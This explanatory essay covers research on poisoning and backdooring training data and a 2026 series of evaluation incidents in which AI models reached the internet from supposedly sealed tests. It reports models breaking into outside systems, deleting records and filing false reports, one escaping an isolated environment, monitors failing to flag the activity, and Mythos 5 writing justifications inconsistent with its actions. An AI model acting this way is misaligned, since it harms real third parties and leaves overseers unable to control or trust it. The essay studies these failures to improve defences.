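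This affects where defenders should focus. Limiting the size of adjustments takes about as much computing as averaging them, while some more elaborate defences need computation that grows with the square of the number of devices in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the simple limit protected about as well, even when more devices were compromised than they considered realistic.

The realistic percentages are estimates from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody had counted compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the result. The team had to simulate the attacks on public data because companies keep the real data private. It also didn't test backdoors, which an attacker might be able to plant with fewer devices. Still, the earlier assumptions were at least 200 times higher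 than the realistic percentages, so they would be too high even if those percentages were off by a good deal.

### What $60 could change

Research on models trained on web data had the opposite problem. Hundreds of papers assumed that an attacker could alter a small part of a dataset, then studied the damage or the defences. Few examined whether an outsider could do it. No one knew of a real attack on a web-scale dataset, and it was easy to assume that the practical obstacles were too great. People who downloaded these datasets also tended to trust that the files were the same ones the maintainers had collected.

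In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked ten popular image datasets and found that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images. For $1,000, an outsider could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.01% or less of the training data.

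The researchers worked out the costs from public prices and monitored how often people still downloaded the files, without altering the real datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have affected. To test whether such small shares mattered, they changed 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The model misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets and found no signs that someone had already exploited the weakness.

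The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a kind of fingerprint that lets a user reject any file that has changed. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download program. However, the check also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, which happens often on the web. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, whether or not they were poisoned. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes at all.

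Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an outsider could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers use for training. They made several cautious assumptions but still expected Wikipedia's editing limits to keep a real attacker below this figure. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication.

It is hard to say how serious 6.5% of Wikipedia would be for a language model, because that depends on whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern training collection. So 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.004% of the collection, far below the 0.1% that researchers had used in experiments on language models,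 but it is still several hundred thousand articles.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. One influential study found that poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough to plant backdoors in language models of several sizes, but it trained all of them on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was also the same number of documents for each model.

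In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model's dataset was over 20 times the size of the smallest's. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

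The backdoor was meant to be harmless, making the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. According to Anthropic's account of the study, this behaviour is easy to measure during training, whereas many others show up reliably only after further training for a specific task. The researchers measured it using perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably degraded text.

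At all four sizes, the backdoor failed with 100 documents, and the increase exceeded 200 with 250 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the data is 420,000 divided by the total number of tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed to control 0.1% of the data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
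|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Someone who believed that an attacker needed 0.1% of the training data would have overestimated the number of documents required by a factor of about 30 for the smallest model and 600 for the largest. They would also have expected larger models to be harder to attack, since few attackers could supply 155,000 documents. If the number stays at 250, larger datasets don't provide that protection, and they give an attacker more places to plant documents. This person would therefore have underestimated the threat, and by more with each new generation of models.

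The researchers gave each model the same 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and without it the text stayed normal. They repeated every set-up three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The larger models had also been trained on more text, so opposite effects of size and data could have cancelled out. To check this, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack succeeded.

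The experiments included only three counts of poisoned documents, so they don't establish that the required number is exactly constant. It could be anywhere between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it might have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing the result. But measurements during training suggest that it didn't increase with size. In the runs where the attack succeeded, the 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after only 100 to 125. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

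Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Phrases that only resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. In the other experiment, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This behaviour is more worrying than gibberish, but developers usually choose their fine-tuning data themselves, so outsiders have less opportunity to poison it.

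Anthropic judged that publishing the number 250 would help defenders more than attackers, since a defender can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an approach. It also argued that attackers had mostly been limited by the difficulty of getting anything into a training set, not by uncertainty about how much they needed.

The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach the training set, and most attempts to insert one would fail before then. Graf and colleagues later estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. For one route they studied, about 0.13% of attempts would survive collection and filtering, so getting 250 documents through would take around 190,000 attempts. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider achievable with automation. No documents would have got through by a second route that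 looked similar. They simulated both routes on a single public set of filters, and a large company's own filters may let through more or less.

### Harder behaviours and later training

The 2025 experiments left three large gaps. The biggest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. And the researchers did not give their models all the later training that a commercial model receives, which might remove a backdoor. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible but says it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

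In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make computer-operating agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters run a harmful command after a trigger. They poisoned only the initial training data, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages.

When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor survived later training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. On a single attempt, the largest model gave it about half the time. Models trained on clean data never gave it. Later training therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, and in these tests it was less effective on larger models.

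With 250 documents, however, the success rate was 0.0% at every size. This is weaker support than it appears for the objection that a harder behaviour needs more material, because the two studies used documents of different lengths. Judging by the percentages that Hu and colleagues report, their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the 2025 study, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. A fairer comparison is their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In that test, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts allowed and the less effective trigger. Souly and colleagues produced gibberish far more reliably with a similar amount of text.

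It is unclear whether this harder behaviour requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share. The main experiments can't distinguish the two, because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, as in the older study that used 0.1%. In smaller tests where the data grew with the model, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These results fit neither rule, and each comes from a single run. Chance has a large effect, since three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at 0.1% gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% with the same trigger.

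Experiments by Graf and colleagues give better support for a fixed amount, although they were not designed to test it. The researchers poisoned models of five sizes to prefer one company over a competitor, and trained each on an amount of text proportional to its size. When 0.001% of the text was poisoned, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.1 points in one with 709 million parameters. But the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text, and therefore 11 times as much poison. With similar amounts of poison, the difference between the two models fell from 8.1 points to 1.6. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 shifted the larger one by 11.1.

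Unlike Hu and colleagues, they found that later training removed more of the effect from the largest model than from the smallest. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The two studies differ in the behaviour they taught, the size of the models and the later training, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A developer can't safely infer from either study whether its own training removes backdoors, and would have to test that training.

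### Where percentages still apply

A fixed count seems to describe backdoors, at least simple ones. It does not describe poisoning that makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law,

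damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1 and C stayed the same, a fixed number of poisoned documents would do one-twentieth of the damage in a dataset 20 times as large. In practice both values rose with model size in their experiments, so the dilution would be less predictable, but the share still matters.

A plausible reason for the difference is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. General damage affects ordinary text, so every clean document helps to repair it. The earlier research on federated learning studied attacks on overall accuracy, so it was right to use percentages, but it chose percentages that no attacker was likely to reach. Research on backdoors in language models was wrong to use percentages at all,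 although the ones it used were often much smaller.

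## Test environments that were believed to be cut off from the internet

Developers test models in an evaluation environment (the computers, network and instructions for a test), which may be set up incorrectly. In 2026, Anthropic and the testing company Irregular believed that certain test machines had no internet connection. The machines were connected, and in seven test runs Claude models used the connection to break into outside organisations' systems.

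### Why testers isolate a model and switch off its safeguards

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the tester hides secret information on a machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The scenario is fictional, and the model can choose its own method. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025 and uses the results to help design safeguards before it releases a model.

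Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block misuse. They would stop a hacking test almost immediately. When Anthropic later ran three sets of its classifiers on records of such tests, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Testers therefore switch the classifiers off to measure what the model itself can do, though the model usually keeps its safety training.

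Anthropic writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Isolation does the job that classifiers do in normal use. However well the model attacks, it should be able to reach only machines built for the exercise.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because human attackers use the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, since a test without it may miss risks that appear after release. Some evaluations therefore have internet access on purpose, and an engineer can't tell from an exercise's subject matter whether it is one of them. The engineer has to rely on documentation or check the machines.

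### What Anthropic and Irregular believed

Irregular built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Access was available, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration neither knew about. Irregular says that access was "unintentionally made available" and plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on the set-up and assumptions of each exercise. Neither company explains in its account who was supposed to check the connection.

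Irregular also wrongly believed that no real organisation shared the name of a company its engineers had invented for one exercise. They typically run a background check on such names, but this time they missed a little-known website whose address matched. The match would have been harmless on a sealed network, where models looking for the company could only have found the fictional one. With the connection open, it led models to a real organisation. Even a careful check can go out of date as people register new addresses, and Irregular now says that testers need to review names before each run.

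The prompt made matters worse because it described the network without giving a rule about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that none of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the tester is wrong about the network, the instruction still makes sense, but the claim is false, and a model that finds a working connection has some reason to think that what it sees is part of the simulation. Anthropic at first thought this was largely why its models had attacked real systems, but later revised that account.

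### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed only after this disclosure. It searched its transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
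|---|---|
| 23 July | Began the search, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Had identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Notified Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Published its findings |
| August | Found transcripts that the search had missed, and a fourth incident among them |
| 9 September | Published the fourth incident and the results of a much wider scan |

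The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of these runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same organisation and were counted as a single incident. The earliest incident happened in April, so the open connection went unnoticed for about three months.

The incidents caused limited harm. In the first report, Anthropic judged that the most serious effect was a model obtaining credentials from one organisation and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It later added that the model had deleted records. In another incident, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's database. The third incident affected one company's application. In the fourth, a model gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's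 personal information.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and says the trouble usually came after hundreds of turns. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have needed to pick about 15,000 for a 50% chance.

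Even the right transcript would not have stood out, because transcripts of hacking tests are full of attacks. Irregular points out that most monitoring tools flag the attacks that a model is supposed to make. When Anthropic later scored the models' actions in the first three incidents, its classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A newer monitor caught the incidents reliably because, instead of looking for attacks in general, it checks the assumption that the model is confined, by looking for attempts to leave the test environment or for unexpected internet access.

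### The transcripts that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that was going to review the incidents, Anthropic found more runs that had also had internet access but that its own search had missed. One of them contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the partner in this case too. The problem therefore went back further than April, the earliest date Anthropic had reported in July.

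Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and left much of the first search to an AI agent. The search also covered only runs in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Selecting runs this way was risky, since the company was investigating because it could no longer be sure which environments were sealed.

The next scan depended much less on anyone's beliefs about the environments. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

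Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but four cases are too few to show how sensitive the scan is. A scan that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The people who designed the scan also knew what these four looked like, which would make them easier to find than unfamiliar incidents. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

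The result was also limited by severity, so it did not rule out less serious cases. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from October that Anthropic's agents had tried to access a range of government websites, filled out visa applications and sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The visa forms were incomplete, and the government processed none of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agents submitted one application in May and 19 in August, after Anthropic had published its first report on the July search. Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process again.

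METR also scanned its own evaluations. At the end of August, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). It promised a more detailed update, and Anthropic's experience suggests treating the first result as provisional.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how often a test environment is less sealed than its operators think. Most runs with an open connection end without a break-in, so nobody has a reason to check the settings. After the July incidents, Anthropic checked recent evaluations in its own environments and found misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in outside those environments, and they might have stayed unknown without the search.

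### Checking the connection beforehand

Anthropic concluded in July that it would have helped to validate all internet access paths carefully before the evaluations began and to monitor the logs in real time. In August it added that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It had spent months tightening security around its own systems, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such checks "basic control measures".

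Anthropic's judgement comes with hindsight, but it is convincing because the check is direct. Before running any model, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test machine. A single response shows that the machine is not cut off from the internet. Reading transcripts reveals the error only after a model has found the connection and done something noticeable with it, which happened in about one run in 23,500.

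The check has to cover every path to the internet, as Anthropic's wording implies. Its incidents involved more than one route, so an engineer who tested one machine in one exercise could have found no connection and still been wrong about the others. Someone also has to repeat the check, because settings change between runs. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to permit only the connection to the model's own interface. Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access.

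Time pressure may help explain why nobody had run a connection test. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations across several models, each possibly with different settings. But a connection test takes little time compared with thousands of simulations, each lasting hundreds of turns. Semafor reported that by early August Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them.

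### One supplier and four developers

Other developers had used the same environments. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August that closely resembles Anthropic's. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and one attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026) that week. According to a Reuters story in The News, Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

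Google's case became public much later. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes a September report that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test by Irregular. Google had known since July but made no announcement until the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google said the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because its model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it found that the company was real. A count made in August would have included three developers instead of four.

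All four affected developers relied on one supplier, so a single error could mislead all of them. Their case is therefore weak evidence that developers often make such mistakes independently. It does show that a customer's confidence that an environment is isolated adds little evidence if every customer got that confidence from the same source. Any of the four could have found the problem for the rest by testing the connection.

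Irregular and Anthropic also describe the extent of the error differently. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic writes that its four incidents occurred in different exercises, all within Irregular's evaluation environment. If only one scenario was faulty, withdrawing it would solve the problem, but a fault in the shared environment would make every exercise there suspect. Irregular cut off internet access for all tests, which deals with both possibilities.

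### A boundary that failed at OpenAI

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search had a different cause, a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw broke the boundary around OpenAI's evaluation, which ran in what the company called a "highly isolated environment", with no direct internet access.

The check that Anthropic wished it had made would probably not have helped OpenAI. An engineer who tried to reach an outside address from OpenAI's test machine would have been blocked, and would have correctly reported that the environment had no direct connection. The mistake was to assume that the models inside could not get past the boundary. To test that assumption, someone or something at least as skilled as the model under test has to deliberately try to get out. A failed escape attempt is also much weaker evidence than a failed connection, as Cloudflare found when its engineers could not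 steal a key from their own server.

This is presumably why Anthropic now wants the tested model to look for weaknesses in a rehearsal before an evaluation begins. The model may still find something on its thousandth run that it missed in the rehearsal, so Anthropic advises partners who plan hundreds or thousands of runs to rehearse at length.

### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

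The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that the institute wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers. It did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to act against real people and organisations.

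AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs. AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm in the real world.

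Ten runs in 122 is about 1,900 times the rate Anthropic found in its first search, but the two figures measure different things. AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's agents also had a working connection in every run and a difficult task. In many of the runs Anthropic searched, the model may have solved the exercise or given up without looking for a way out.

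AISI's expectation had some basis. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and had not thought it necessary to tell agents with safety training to leave outsiders alone. It now says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI may have been right at first and become wrong when it moved to a newer model, like the administrator who installed a new version of OpenSSL.

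The case also casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's proposed remedies. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. Some agents still went further. The prompt did not explain what the internet connection was for, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed. Better instructions would probably reduce the problem, but a tester who relied on them alone would be making another untested assumption about how agents behave.

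### Who noticed, and how

AISI found its problem fastest, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff reviewed the agent's work within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI concedes that this monitoring was not designed to watch evaluations, and that a monitor built for that purpose could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

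OpenAI's security team noticed the Hugging Face intrusion internally, and Hugging Face independently detected and stopped it. Hugging Face had announced the attack the week before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The underlying behaviour began more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's summary of OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI trusted the boundary around its models and apparently did not recognise in time what they were doing behind it.

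Anthropic took the longest to notice. It found its incidents months after they happened, and only because OpenAI had published its own failure. Nobody outside the company had reported them. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. A tester who relied on complaints to reveal a leak would have kept believing that the network was sealed. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

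## An explanation taken from a model's own reasoning, then tested

An open internet connection let Anthropic's models break into real organisations' systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked. On 30 July 2026, relying largely on what the models had written while they worked, Anthropic gave as its main explanation that they had thought they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had tested this explanation and it had failed for Mythos 5, the model they were most worried about, so Anthropic had the wrong cause for that model. A separate explanation for another model, Opus 4.7, held up fairly well. A third model had stopped its attack unprompted, which had looked encouraging, but it seldom stopped when the researchers reran it.

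### Why the first explanation seemed sufficient

These models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before each action. Anthropic read the chains of thought from the three incidents it knew of at the time and found that the models had mostly treated real systems as parts of the exercise. It concluded that they had acted, "arguably reasonably", on a false belief, because the prompt had told them they had no internet access. The incidents therefore seemed closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

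This was a plausible reading, and the models had kept to their assigned task throughout. They had also written their reasoning as they worked, so it looked more trustworthy than an excuse given afterwards. Anthropic was in a hurry and published six days after identifying the incidents. On the day Anthropic published, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported as fact that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation".

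But the July report already contained evidence that didn't fit. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Only an internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Because this was the newest of the three, Anthropic saw a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it said it would need more tests to be confident.

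A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of why it acted, because models don't always write down everything that influences them. A model may also state a belief because it permits what the model is already doing. If a model writes that its target is simulated and then attacks, the statement could be the reason for the attack or a justification for it, and the transcript would look the same either way.

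### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling can help separate these possibilities. Researchers can cut a transcript off at any point and have the model continue from there many times. They can also change one piece of evidence before restarting, then compare how often the model takes the same action. If the model attacks because it thinks the target is simulated, it should attack less often when it sees signs that the target is real. If the belief is only a justification, the model may write something different and attack anyway.

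When a rerun lasts several turns (rounds of reasoning and action), Anthropic has another Claude model simulate the replies from outside systems, so nobody gets hurt. A separate model grades the results. The simulated replies and edited evidence may not be fully realistic, and the graders can make mistakes. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should skew the results for both.

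A hundred reruns of one transcript all start from the same history, so they show what else the model might have done from that point, but not how often it would reach it.

### Mythos 5 changed what it wrote more than what it did

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 at two points in its run, one while it was exploring and had done nothing harmful, and the other just before it committed to its attack. They added either signs that the internet was real or signs that it was fake, and let the model continue for five turns.

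At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns when it saw signs of a real internet, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever signs it saw. At the earlier point, the share was between 74% and 89%, and the evidence had no significant effect. If July's explanation were right, such a large change in what the model wrote about its target should have been followed by a clear drop in harmful actions.

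The belief did matter somewhat. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued the attack by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it seems to have needed near certainty that the internet was real before it would stop. A careful tester would want it to stop unless it was nearly certain that the target was fake.

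Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. To measure the bias, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so for only about 1% during the incident. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Someone who trusted that statement would reasonably discount some contrary signs. The resampling is better evidence because its reruns kept the original prompt.

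The researchers also paused the transcript and asked the model whether it was affecting real systems. Soon after it had committed to the attack, it acknowledged that it might be in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it carried the attack out, more than a thousand actions later, it acknowledged this in almost none. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming there was no risk at all in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as willing to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that nobody would read its answer. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of a settled belief.

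Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave similar hints. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. These tools can produce false details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Clear limits in the prompt, the remedy Anthropic had suggested in July, might still work if the model reads them before it starts down a harmful path, but this experiment didn't test that. The incident involved almost 1,900 actions,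 so an instruction at the start would have had to keep working for a long time.

AISI tested the same model on a transcript from its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 had described a real software maintainer as a simulated persona. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary the model relies on when its record gets too long to keep in full. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that continuing was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the summary also contained a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

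This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line was enough. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had read, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary that was further back in the transcript with every turn. AISI's result is not fully independent, because its researchers shared findings with Anthropic and were investigating a failure in their own test. But they used a different transcript and different edits, and still found a large gap between Mythos 5's statements and its actions.

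### Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission

The belief in a simulation had never explained the Opus 4.7 incident, because the model had written that its target was real. Anthropic had said in July that the model assumed the company was part of the challenge. In September the researchers tested this by adding evidence of two kinds:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
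|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Nearly all of the 23% involved only reading pages or data. So Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but not to more evidence that the company was real, as the July explanation would predict.

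The explanation was still rather generous to the model, which had the information it needed to doubt its assumption but almost never checked. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked directly whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it was not authorised.

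Anthropic has not yet run these experiments on the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A first look suggests that believing the environment was simulated doesn't explain the model's behavior there either. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, though in 87% of that reasoning it treated the systems as related to the exercise. It also tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup kept the command from working.

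### The research model rarely stopped when rerun

The most reassuring result in July came from the internal research model, which had recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

July's account was right about why the model had stopped. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But the account was wrong to treat the stop as typical of the model. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the transcript more closely, because it records only one continuation.

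Despite the 5.5% figure, the model might often have stopped eventually. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances were closely linked, a model that continued once might continue every time. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Changing the exercise would probably have worked better than providing more evidence. The trouble began when the model's intended target shut down automatically, and the model had no good way to quit. The researchers reran that part of the exercise with an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that the target was gone. This result supports the part of July's account in which the trouble came from how the tests were run.

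### Replicas of the exercise

To see how often such behaviour arises from a fresh start, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports a sample of 150 runs without saying whether that is per model. It probably is, because an even split of 150 runs among the models couldn't produce these percentages. If so, the margins of error from chance are about 6 to 8 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two.

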